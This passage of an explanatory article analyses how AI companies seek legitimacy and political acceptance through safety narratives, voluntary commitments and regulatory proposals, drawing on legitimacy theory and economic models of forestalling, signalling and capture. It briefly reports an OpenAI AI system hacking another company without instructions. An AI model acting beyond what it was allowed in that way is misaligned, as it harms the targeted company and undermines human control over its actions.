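# Legitimacy and public trust in the politics of AI companies: safety narratives, democratic credibility and their effect on regulation

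## What legitimacy, trust and political acceptance mean for an AI company

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need political acceptance, which means that voters, legislators and officials let them operate on terms they can live with. Much of what these companies publish about safety and ask of governments serves partly to win it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, as Berkowitz recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Oversight did not quickly follow, even though leading companies were asking for it to be applied to their own technology. Olson, in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), blamed distrust of the companies,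 but there were other causes. According to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, President Trump dismissed the calls as a "conspiracy", and Congress, long reluctant to regulate technology, was weeks from an election.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Arguments about AI companies often confuse two meanings of legitimacy. A company has descriptive legitimacy when some audience believes that its power or conduct is proper. It has normative legitimacy when that power or conduct is in fact justified, whatever anyone believes. Surveys can measure the first but cannot establish the second, because people may approve of a company that holds power nobody should hold, or disapprove of one that is acting as it should.

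Research on organisations mostly uses the descriptive sense, and much of it starts from the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, dropped the word "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation and status. The distinction matters for AI because someone may enjoy a chatbot and admire its maker, and still think that a private company has no right to decide how fast such technology should advance.

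Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three types by what they rest on.

- Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A business whose programmers work faster with a company's model has a reason to accept that company. The reason weakens when a cheaper model does the job.
- Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the conduct is right. Altman appealed to it in September 2026 when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.
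- Cognitive legitimacy rests on an organisation being easy to understand and taken for granted. Reinecke and Bommel describe it as largely subconscious: people sort an organisation into a class they already know. Few people stop to question a spell-checker. A company that warns of catastrophe from its own product is much harder to place.

The types of legitimacy can work against each other. In July 2026 Altman proposed an "IAEA for AI", a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison makes an AI company easier to understand, but it also groups the company with nuclear power, which few people take for granted, instead of with ordinary software.

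Deephouse and colleagues also sort organisations by how an audience regards them. An organisation is "accepted" if nobody is questioning it, "proper" if someone has recently examined and approved it, "debated" if people actively disagree about it, and "illegitimate" if the prevailing view is that it should change radically or cease to exist. A food company that passes its inspections is proper to the inspectors and merely accepted by its shoppers. In September 2026, the leading AI companies were debated on two grounds. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after its AI system hacked another company without instructions to do so. Evidence of better control could answer this kind of challenge, which concerns performance. Senator Bernie Sanders challenged the activity itself. He wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and better test results would not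 obviously answer his objection.

Deephouse and colleagues report that most people and institutions will deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate, and that legitimate organisations have wide freedom to run their own affairs, while those whose legitimacy is debated are closely monitored. They cite studies in which legitimacy was associated with better survival among non-profits in Toronto and hospitals in the United States. The pattern is well supported, but it applies only loosely to AI companies, because hospitals and charities do not usually warn that their own work might end in disaster.

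Political philosophy offers tests of legitimacy in the normative sense that do not depend on popularity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied one to six arrangements for governing AI, including the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments. The test is whether an arrangement comes with public justifications that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices "adequate", because any qualified reviewer can examine the evidence and the advisory committees sit in public. Rost rated the use of algorithms in criminal sentencing "strained", because trade secrecy kept even the Wisconsin Supreme Court from checking how one of them worked. These are a single analyst's ratings, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses.

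### Legitimacy from results and from participation

To be legitimate, an AI company's power needs a justification. The best-known account of what justifies a government's power comes from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) begins with Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". "Government by the people" points to input legitimacy, which comes from participation. Citizens have a duty to obey because the decisions express their own preferences. "Government for the people" points to output legitimacy, which comes from results. Citizens have a duty to obey because the decisions serve their common interest and deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve.

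AI companies appeal to both results and participation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) appealed to results by writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and to participation by writing that society must have a say in how the technology is used.

Scharpf thought each source of legitimacy had limits. Majority rule justifies overruling a minority only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, and a search for consensus may block every effective solution. Legitimacy based on results needs safeguards too, because people in power may serve themselves and call it the common interest. Democracies guard against this with individual rights, independent courts, open criticism and elections. A company answers to its board, its owners and whatever regulators the law provides, but the public cannot vote out its chief executive. So a company's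 promise of cures, even a sincere one, is not a complete argument from results unless there is also some way to hold the company to it.

Legitimacy also depends on who "the people" are. Scharpf's example was the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. A model trained in California likewise affects people in countries whose voters have no power over the company or the government that regulates it.

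The analogy is limited because Scharpf was writing about the authority to make and enforce binding decisions, and AI companies cannot tax or imprison anyone. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third element, "throughput", which fits companies better. It refers to how accountable, transparent and open to consultation the decision-making process is. Outsiders rarely take part in an AI company's decisions and cannot yet judge the long-run results, but they can at least ask to see how the decisions are made.

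### Trust, trustworthiness and social licence

Trust is willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is deserving that trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called three common claims misconceived: that trust has declined, that we should have more of it, and that we should rebuild it. More trust is a poor aim because some people do not deserve any. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. The proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" (VoiceTube's transcript), which means judging how trustworthy someone is in a particular respect. O'Neill suggests checking for competence, honesty and reliability.

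A company can pass one of these checks and still be rejected. Olson reported that the technology investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere in proposing regulation, but objected: "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Baker's objection concerns legitimacy, because it is about who should hold the power, so further proof of Amodei's good character would not resolve it.

Trust can also change independently of trustworthiness. A company may become more careful without anyone noticing, or become better liked without changing anything it does. Becoming better liked is often cheaper, which is why critics suspect ethics washing, the use of ethical language or programmes to improve an image without changing conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, people may also be unable to will themselves to trust without evidence that the other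 party is trustworthy, and an AI company holds most of that evidence itself. The entry deals mainly with trust between individuals. A corporation is a harder case because its leaders and owners can change after the public has decided to rely on it.

Executives and consultants often use the phrase "social licence to operate" to cover all this. It means the continuing, informal approval of the people a business affects, beyond its legal permits. The phrase comes from mining, where a company could have every permit it needed and still find neighbours blocking the road to its mine. Most accounts credit Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome. He used it at a meeting with World Bank staff in 1997, a year after waste from a mine the company part-owned had polluted a river in the Philippines.

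The licence metaphor fits AI models awkwardly. A mine or a data centre has identifiable neighbours, but it is much less clear who could grant or revoke a licence for a model that people use all over the world. No one issues such a licence or can say when it has expired. The idea that distrust has consequences still applies, however. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that when people distrust a new technology, they adopt it more slowly and call for more oversight. It cites the broad history of cars, television and the internet, but that history does not show how much distrust is needed to produce these effects or how long a government will wait before responding.

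Political acceptance is a lower bar than any of these. A company may have it because officials trust it, need its products, or cannot agree on what to do. ABC News quoted Senator Rick Scott, who listed tasks that Congress had left undone and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" A safety narrative is a company's public account of the dangers of its technology and of why it can be relied on to handle them. The absence of a law is poor evidence that such a narrative has worked, because a company can escape regulation under a legislature like this without persuading anyone.

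### Whose acceptance a company needs

Scharpf, in a later paper, called legitimacy a "relational concept", and for AI companies the relations are many. Six audiences matter most.

- The public votes, buys and lives beside data centres, which Berkowitz described as unpopular by September 2026.
- Legislators write the laws, and they do not act as one body. While Congress hesitated, the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).
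- The executive branch enforces laws, buys AI and can act without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 a presidential order asked companies to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release, Dawn reported, and left the decision to them.
- Customers want useful products at a good price, and business customers also worry that an AI supplier may turn into a competitor.
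- Rivals can oppose rules that a leading company supports. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Hence the fear of regulatory capture: regulation shaped to serve the regulated companies rather than the public.
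- A company's own staff can resign or speak out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his departure, an event that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) set beside the industry's own pleas for restraint.

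The same conduct can win over one of these audiences and alienate another. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove restrictive clauses from a contract up for renewal, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to suspend use of the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign competitors. Anthropic went to court and said that the restriction would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. An analysis from Fudan University treats the dispute as a core element of the company's safety narrative. The refusal may have earned Anthropic moral legitimacy with other audiences, but it lost the company the support of the executive branch, which was both a customer and a regulator.

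The September calls for a slower pace also divided audiences. They met a demand that many employees had already made, but markets around the world dipped the following Monday, according to Olson. Supporters of open models, which companies can customise and run more cheaply, feared that new rules would give the leading laboratories too much power. Anthropic had named METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as a possible outside evaluator, but sceptics in the industry replied that financial and personal ties between the two would rule METR out for competitors.

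Research on other companies found similar splits. Deephouse and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Lamin and Zaheer of firms accused of using sweatshop labour. Highly defensive replies slowed the firms' recovery with the general public, while investors responded differently to the same tactics. Deephouse and colleagues advise reassuring "enough sources on enough criteria enough of the time".

### Frameworks, commitments and proposals

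Companies offer that reassurance in three main forms. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a policy might say that the company will not release a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon without stronger safeguards. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023.

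A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Amodei made another in the September essay, promising that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents.

A policy proposal is a plan for government action, usually covering the whole industry. In his essay, Amodei also proposes common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman's proposed "IAEA for AI" is a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies. Such plans conflict, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described executives flooding Washington with rival proposals, split over whether safety comes from spreading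 powerful AI or containing it.

A commitment burdens a company as soon as the company acts on it, whereas a proposal burdens it little until a government adopts it, and may then weigh more heavily on rivals. Within hours of the essay, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, used this difference to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic. He dared them to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a failure to do so would expose "just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei had already argued against companies slowing down without the government, because some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult without its support, and a slowdown longer than the American lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. These are real reasons, but a company that did not want to slow down would give the same ones, and an outsider cannot tell from the essay whether that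 is the case.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Whether efforts to win acceptance change what governments do is a question about causes, and the available evidence comes at it from several sides.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | By what routes could company conduct lead to more, less or different regulation? | Which routes operate in practice |
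| Company texts | What do companies promise, and how do they ask governments to treat them? | Whether they act accordingly |
| Audits | Do companies keep the promises that outsiders can check? | Conduct out of sight, and whether voters or officials care |
| Records of public consultation and company structure | Do outsiders gain any real influence over decisions? | Whether that influence wins acceptance |
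| Surveys | How far do people trust AI companies, and do they want regulation? | What shaped their opinions, and whether governments respond |
| Experiments | Does learning of voluntary action make people want less regulation? | Whether the effect lasts and reaches legislation |
| Regulatory records from other industries | What happened to regulation after companies acted voluntarily? | Whether AI will follow the same course |
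| The history of AI laws, 2023 to 2026 | What did companies request, and what did governments do? | Whether the requests caused the outcome |
| The 2026 US elections | Where did AI money go, and how did the candidates fare? | Why people voted as they did |

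## Theories of how company conduct could change regulation

Voluntary restraint by AI companies could make a strict law less likely, because people see less need for one, or more likely, because it shows that restraint is affordable. Economists have built formal models of both effects, mostly with polluting factories in mind. Other scholars doubt that companies keep their published commitments, or suspect that an industry will shape whatever law it gets. A simpler view is that governments tolerate companies they find useful or rich and give little weight to how those companies behave.

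### Forestalling a stricter law

Forestalling is voluntary action by companies that lowers the demand for a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) gave the standard account in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. It starts from the fact that people who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. They will do so only if they expect the law's benefits to them to outweigh the effort and expense.

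1. The companies choose how far to restrain themselves while no law obliges them to.
2. The people who would gain from a law look at what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign.
3. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. If they stay at home, only the voluntary measures remain.

The companies work out in advance the smallest offer that would keep campaigners from pushing for a law, and they make it if it costs them less than the law and the political fight over it. A business that wants to keep a competitor out of its market usually makes entry less rewarding, for instance by threatening a price war. Companies also make political action less rewarding, but they do it by giving citizens part of what the law would have brought, so that citizens would gain less from the law.

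Suppose a strict law on testing AI models is worth 100 to its advocates and a successful campaign costs them 60, for a net gain of 40. If the companies adopt voluntary measures worth 45 to the advocates, the law would add only 55, which is less than the campaign costs. The advocates then don't campaign, and they are 5 better off than if they had campaigned and won.

| Situation | What advocates think the law would add | Cost of a campaign | Do they campaign? | What they end up with |
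|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary measures | 100 | 60 | Yes | 40 |
| Measures worth 45 | 55 | 60 | No | 45 |
| Measures worth 15 that advocates believe are worth 45 | 55 | 60 | No | 15 |
| Measures worth 45, aroused public | 55 | 30 | Yes | 70 |
| Measures worth 71, aroused public | 29 | 30 | No | 71 |

The gain does not depend on the particular numbers. If the law is worth B to advocates, a campaign costs C and the measures are worth v, advocates do not campaign when B − v is less than C. This means v is more than B − C, which is what a campaign would have left them. So any honest offer large enough to stop a campaign also leaves the advocates better off.

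This result does not hold if companies deceive advocates. Advocates who think that measures worth 15 are worth 45 do not campaign, and end up 25 worse off than if they had. Public anger raises the amount companies must offer to prevent a campaign. If an accident angers people enough to cut the cost of a campaign to 30, the companies must offer more than 70, and may prefer to risk legislation instead. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the role of threats in US toxic chemical records, which show that firms cut their releases as conservation groups gained members.

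The sums also assume that a campaign is sure to succeed. If it has only an even chance, the law's expected value is 50, less than the 60 it costs to fight for it, and the advocates won't campaign even if the companies offer nothing. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, describe a related result by the economist David Baron. In Baron's model, a company meets the government's demands only up to the point where the government would deadlock over anything stricter, though it may do more to avoid a campaign by activists. An AI company facing a divided Congress may therefore have little regulation to forestall.

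Thomas Lyon, one of the economists behind the original model, argued in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that the public is unlikely to suffer even if the measures disappoint, because activists who did not campaign have saved their resources and can use them later. This argument holds if the activists discover the shortfall in time. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the pollution in a river, but outsiders may learn that an AI model's safety tests were inadequate only after the model has done harm.

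### Buying time from a regulator

In the original forestalling model, no law comes until citizens organise. In Egorov and Harstad's model, a regulator can step in at any moment. Both sides would rather the company restrain itself than the government impose a rule, because a rule means inspections for the regulator and paperwork for the company. But the company would most like neither side to act, which is the outcome the regulator likes least. The regulator waits if she expects the company to restrain itself soon, but the company does nothing if it expects her to wait. No fixed plan is stable, so each side acts at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

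The company's rate is r(s − q)/q and the regulator's is rc/k, where r is the discount rate for both. The yearly cost of restraint to the company is c, and k is the extra yearly cost to the company if the government imposes it. The yearly value of restraint to the regulator is s, and q is the regulator's cost of running a rule. With r at 5%, c at 10, k at 5, s at 20 and q at 5, the company's rate is 0.15 a year and the regulator's is 0.10. The average wait is then four years, with a 40% chance that the government imposes the restraint. If q doubles to 10, the average wait grows to nearly seven years and the chance of a government rule rises to 67%.

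Surprisingly, a regulator ends up regulating more often when regulating is more burdensome for her. The burden makes her willing to wait for a company to act voluntarily even when it is unlikely to. A company that knows this will rarely act voluntarily, and she then has to regulate.

Egorov and Harstad's regulator would act at once if the company had no way to regulate itself. The possibility of self-regulation delays regulation, which helps the company and hurts the activists who want restraint. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, by contrast, the public gains from voluntary action. The models differ in that Maxwell and colleagues' citizens already have the measures when they decide whether to campaign, while Egorov and Harstad's regulator is waiting for measures that may never come. So it matters whether an AI company asks for patience because of tests it already runs or tests it intends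 to run.

The activists in this model can boycott the company but cannot regulate it. Without a regulator, a boycott pressures the company to give in, and the activists can gain because the company is able to restrain itself. With a regulator, the company is no more likely to give in during a boycott than at other times, but the boycott raises the chance of government action. In a later article, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), Egorov and Harstad expected boycotts to be common where customers can easily switch, and regulators to settle matters in concentrated industries. Advanced AI fits both descriptions, since few companies can build the best models but dissatisfied users can easily change chatbots.

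Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that self-regulation is irreversible, but an AI company can rewrite its own safety framework. The second is that the regulator already has the power to act, but in the United States much of that power would have to come from Congress, which has been slow to grant it.

Governments sometimes ask companies to act voluntarily. In an article for the Cato Institute, Lyon argues that industries tend to restrain themselves when the threat of a law is strong, but that US agencies set up voluntary programmes when the threat is weak, because opponents have blocked anything firmer. Such programmes can weaken the threat further, because a company has more reason to fight a bill if it expects a favourable voluntary scheme to follow the bill's defeat.

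### Showing that restraint is affordable

Legislators often hesitate over a rule because they do not know what it would cost. Companies know more about the cost, but they have reasons to misstate it. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, showed how a company could reveal the cost by doing more than the law requires, and so lead legislators to adopt a stricter law.

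The model has two firms and a government that wants the best for society. Each firm can use a cheap, harmful technology or a cleaner, more expensive one, and one firm, the leader, is better at the clean one. Both firms know how much the clean technology costs, but the government does not and fears that it is high. If the cost is low, the leader may switch early, and the government then concludes that the cost is bearable and makes the clean technology compulsory. The leader's costs rise, but its rival's rise more, so the leader gains. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Scott Barrett had already argued in *Environmental Regulation for Competitive Advantage* (1991) that a firm that can meet a tough standard cheaply may want the government to impose it.

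The leader could not get the same result by announcing that the clean technology is cheap. It would profit from the rule even if the announcement were false, so the government has no reason to believe it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. The early switch is a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because it would be too expensive for someone making the claim falsely. AI executives' assurances to Congress that the industry can afford regulation are cheap talk. A laboratory that pays for months of outside testing and still keeps up with its competitors gives better evidence of what testing costs.

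Even a costly signal can mislead if the later gain is large enough. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, with profits multiplied by 1,000, the leader earns 111 while both firms use the old technology. If the clean technology is expensive, the leader earns only 63 by adopting it alone, but 141 once a rule forces the rival to adopt it too. Bluffing therefore costs the leader about 49 now and brings in about 30 later, which is profitable only if the period under the rule counts for more than 1.65 times the period before it. In that case, high-cost leaders sometimes bluff, and the government sometimes imposes a rule that leaves society worse off. The later period matters a great deal to AI companies because they expect their markets to grow enormously.

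Denicolò describes the conditions for this as restrictive. The leader must gain from the rule despite its own higher costs, and must care enough about future profits. The rule must be worth having only if compliance is cheap, and the government must be too pessimistic about compliance costs to impose it without the signal. If a government holds back because it fears falling behind China, showing that testing is inexpensive addresses only part of its concern. Expensive acts can also signal different things. Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's contract terms may show that the company will bear losses for a principle, but it does not show legislators what safety tests cost.

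Some companies with low compliance costs may prefer not to reveal them. Maxwell explains in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a company that takes extensive voluntary action reduces the risk of a law more than one that blends in with its industry. But it also reveals how cheaply it can comply, which makes it a target for strict enforcement if a law passes anyway, while a company that blended in can still hope for leniency.

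Restraint can also change what a company wants from government. Egorov and Harstad cite a model by Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists force one firm to cut its emissions, and the firm then supports regulation because it wants its competitors to bear the same burden. Lyon gives DuPont as an example of a leader whose action helped to bring tighter rules. DuPont offered in 1988 to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals, when it was well ahead in developing substitutes.

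### Regulatory capture

A rule can benefit the leading company and still be good for everyone else. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge because it means the public is worse off. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in a chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

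Stigler held that, as a rule, industries acquire their regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), this happens because a small group of producers with a lot at stake can easily organise to lobby, fund election campaigns and offer jobs to politicians who leave office. Consumers usually lose because they are numerous, poorly informed and unorganised. A critique in ProMarket objects to "as a rule", and the objection is fair, since industries often fight regulation and sometimes fail to stop it.

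Sam Peltzman, another economist, has defended a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Rules that improve health or safety can still reduce competition, because large firms bear the expense more easily. Peltzman's examples are the tests that the US Food and Drug Administration requires of new drugs and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Similarly, an AI audit costing $10 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for a company with sales of $50 million. A law requiring the audit would favour the larger company even if nobody intended this, though the audit might still be worth having.

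To establish capture, a critic has to show that a law departs from what the public needs in a company's favour, and that the company's influence is the reason. Showing that the company supported the law or profited from it is not enough. A company that wants capture needs a law to pass on convenient terms, whereas one that wants to forestall regulation hopes that no strict law will pass. The same company may try for both on different bills.

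*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such political distortions are especially severe when one central agency regulates a general-purpose technology, and questions why government should have a monopoly on regulation. But competition among regulators would also be dangerous if companies could choose the most lenient one.

### When policy and practice come apart

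Voluntary action can honestly forestall a law, or signal what restraint costs, only if the company actually takes it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why it might not. Organisations adopt the policies and departments that society expects because these bring legitimacy. Following the policies to the letter could interfere with daily work, so organisations loosen the connection between the two, which researchers call decoupling, and avoid close inspection. For example, a university can have a detailed teaching policy that none of its lecturers have read.

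An AI company's safety framework might promise a full round of tests before each release, while the staff who run them get a week and an unfinished version of the model. This can happen without anyone planning to deceive. Ethics washing is often more deliberate, and a company can do it without having a detailed policy to break.

Outsiders have trouble detecting either. De Bettignies, Liu and Robinson (2020), in *Nothing but the Truth?*, modelled firms that have an incentive to exaggerate their social responsibility because nobody can verify their statements. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth (2025)* treats staff training and published fairness toolkits as signs that the most committed AI firms have gone beyond ethics washing. This is weak evidence, because a company with a decoupled policy would have the training and toolkits too. Delaying a release because of a failed test would be better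 evidence.

Self-regulation of AI has few means of enforcement. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), it relies on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure. The paper compares four ways of governing AI and finds self-regulation the weakest, partly because three of the mechanisms examined need a trusted outside body to certify the results.

In the worked example, decoupling produces measures that look worth 45 but are really worth 15. Until someone finds out, this is a very cheap way to forestall a law. But a scandal could both reveal the true value and cut the cost of a campaign to 30. Advocates would then expect to gain 85 by spending 30, and a company that had seemed safe from regulation would face a strong campaign for it.

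### Acceptance without trust

Perhaps few people in politics respond to company conduct at all. On this rival view, AI companies keep their freedom because voters and businesses find the products useful, governments want the technology for national security, and the companies have money. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position even when it does not lobby, because officials depend on companies for jobs and growth. A government that depends on the AI industry in this way could distrust it and still not regulate it.

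Companies' efforts to make their products useful can also reduce the need for regulation. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that market pressure leads AI companies to improve their systems and reduce risks voluntarily, especially where users can see the improvement and want it. This is plausible for a chatbot that invents legal cases, because lawyers will notice and switch to another product. It is much less plausible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because ordinary customers do not test for that and most of the victims would not be customers.

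A company's value to national security protects it less reliably than one might expect. Anthropic was useful to the Defense Department, but the two still quarreled over who should set the terms for using its technology.

AI companies spend a lot on their safety narratives, but this does not show that politicians care about public trust. A good reputation for safety also helps the companies recruit researchers and reassure business customers.

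### Predictions that evidence can test

Public opinion offers a fairly direct test of how company conduct could change regulation. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) sets out two hypotheses about how public support for a law changes after companies adopt the practice it would require. Support may fall because people think the companies have the problem under control, or it may rise because the companies have drawn attention to a problem that needs regulation. The theories also differ about what companies should want and what happens when some of them refuse to adopt the practice.

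| Theory | Expected result of voluntary action | What a leading company should want | If only some companies join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | Less demand for a law, and a weaker law or none | No strict law | Little effect, because a law would still add a lot |
| Waiting regulator | Delay, then either self-regulation or a rule | More time | Less reason to wait, if the others seem unlikely to follow |
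| Signalling | A stricter law | A stricter law that burdens rivals | A law becomes more likely, since one leader can reveal the cost |
| Capture | A law that suits the most influential companies | A law on its own terms | Joiners try to write their practices into law, and the others resist |
| Decoupling | Better policies, with little change in practice | Credit without inspection | Joiners behave much like the rest |
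| Acceptance without trust | No effect beyond that of money, usefulness and security value | Freedom to operate | No difference |

Forestalling and signalling differ most clearly when only some companies take part. Suppose the measures are worth 45 when the whole industry adopts them, but the companies that join make up only half of it. If the benefit falls in proportion, the measures are worth 22.5 and a law would add 77.5. That exceeds the campaign's cost of 60, so the measures do not forestall the campaign. Signalling, by contrast, needs only one company, and a leader gains most from a rule when its rivals have not yet complied. In experiments that Malhotra (2019) summarised, breadth (the share of an industry that takes part) reduced support for regulation more than depth (how far the measures go).

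When only some AI companies take precautions, the benefit may be less than proportional to their share of the industry. If half of an industry's factories stop polluting, roughly half of the pollution stops, but if one AI laboratory releases a model that can help someone make a weapon, the other laboratories' precautions prevent very little of the harm.

The order of events will seldom show which theory is right. When a strict law follows voluntary action by companies, the action may have prompted the law, as Denicolò's theory suggests. But the companies may instead have tried to forestall the law and failed, averted a stricter one, or expected the law and complied early. Lobbying records are more informative, because a company that hoped to forestall a law should not have campaigned for it. Even these records cannot distinguish signalling from capture, since in both cases the leading company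 asks for a law that hurts its rivals. The difference depends on whether the law does the public more good than harm, which is disputed for advanced AI.

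## What companies publish about safety and how they ask to be governed

AI companies' requests to governments are weak evidence of whether they hope to prevent a law or shape one, because publishing a request takes little effort. The companies describe their own tests, committees and policies on their websites. In 2026, several also published detailed plans for laws that would bind them and their competitors.

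### The language of safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose these companies because they make widely used chatbots, and left out Microsoft because most of its material was for business customers. They searched each website for pages containing any of seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation). They started with the top 25 results and excluded marketing, duplicates and work by outside authors. By July 2025 they had 38 company updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages.

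They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some people's power seem natural or deserved. Two of the researchers drew up labels for the documents' content, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". They tested the labels separately on samples and revised them. One of the two then labelled all the documents and went through them again for style, including metaphors. Finally, the team looked for patterns across the labels and for what the companies had left out.

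The study found that the companies wrote a lot about responsibility and much less clearly about accountability. Responsibility here means a duty to prevent future harm, which the companies shared among themselves, governments, civil society and users. Accountability means having to answer for harm that has already happened, and the companies did not make clear who would face the consequences. OpenAI, for example, wrote that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A particular person, such as a client, can usually enforce a fiduciary duty in court, but humanity as a whole cannot. Google described companies as "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", but it also warned about users who trust an AI system's answers too much, and it published rules on what users may do with its products.

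The companies welcomed regulation in general but were wary of particular kinds. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". Google said that self-regulation, alone or shared with government, worked best "in the vast majority of instances", and advised governments to change liability law only after thorough research showed that existing law failed. It accepted that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues think Google strengthened its authority over everything else by treating these cases as exceptions.

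All three companies described safety as a continuous cycle of testing, release, monitoring and correction. OpenAI said that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". That is true of most products, but De and colleagues point out that stressing unpredictability also leaves room for failure. OpenAI also presented gradual release as a way to bring people into the conversation about how AI develops. Users learn about a product this way, and they can complain or leave, but they cannot prevent the next release.

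The quotations show that the companies do write like this, but it is harder to judge how typical the quotations are. De and colleagues call some patterns frequent without counting them, and because they searched for "responsibility" and "accountability", they were likely to find documents that dwell on these themes. The documents also vary in age, and in one of them OpenAI calls GPT-4, which it released in 2023, its latest model. The researchers warn that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise.

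A company's wording is poor evidence of its motives. When Anthropic asked for surgical rules, it said that burdensome or illogical ones could discredit the regulation needed to prevent a catastrophe. A company might write that because it wanted weak rules or because it wanted strict rules to last. De and colleagues treat both calls for oversight and resistance to it as ways for companies to build authority, so it is hard to imagine a document that would have counted against their interpretation.

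They also did not study anyone who read the documents, so they cannot tell whether the language persuades voters or officials. They suggest that other researchers use quantitative text analysis to measure how common the language is, and audience surveys and experiments to find out whether it has any effect.

### Five companies' plans for regulation

A plan for a law is easier to assess than a statement of values because it has to specify who does what. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, published on 2 November 2026, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues compare the main policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They call the comparison an initial compilation. Microsoft's statement dates from 2023, when the technology and the politics were very different, so it is better read as history than as an alternative to the 2026 plans.

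The plans involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's existing body for testing AI, and a proposed Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO). Under Google's proposal, the industry would pay for FARO and the government would supervise it.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Who checks | What companies disclose | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The government, for four catastrophic risks | Independent evaluators | Safety framework, test results, regular risk reports and an evaluator's review | Stay in force unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's plan |
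| OpenAI | Only the developer | CAISI before release, and an outside auditor every year | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the company's response | Give way to a comprehensive federal law on the same risks |
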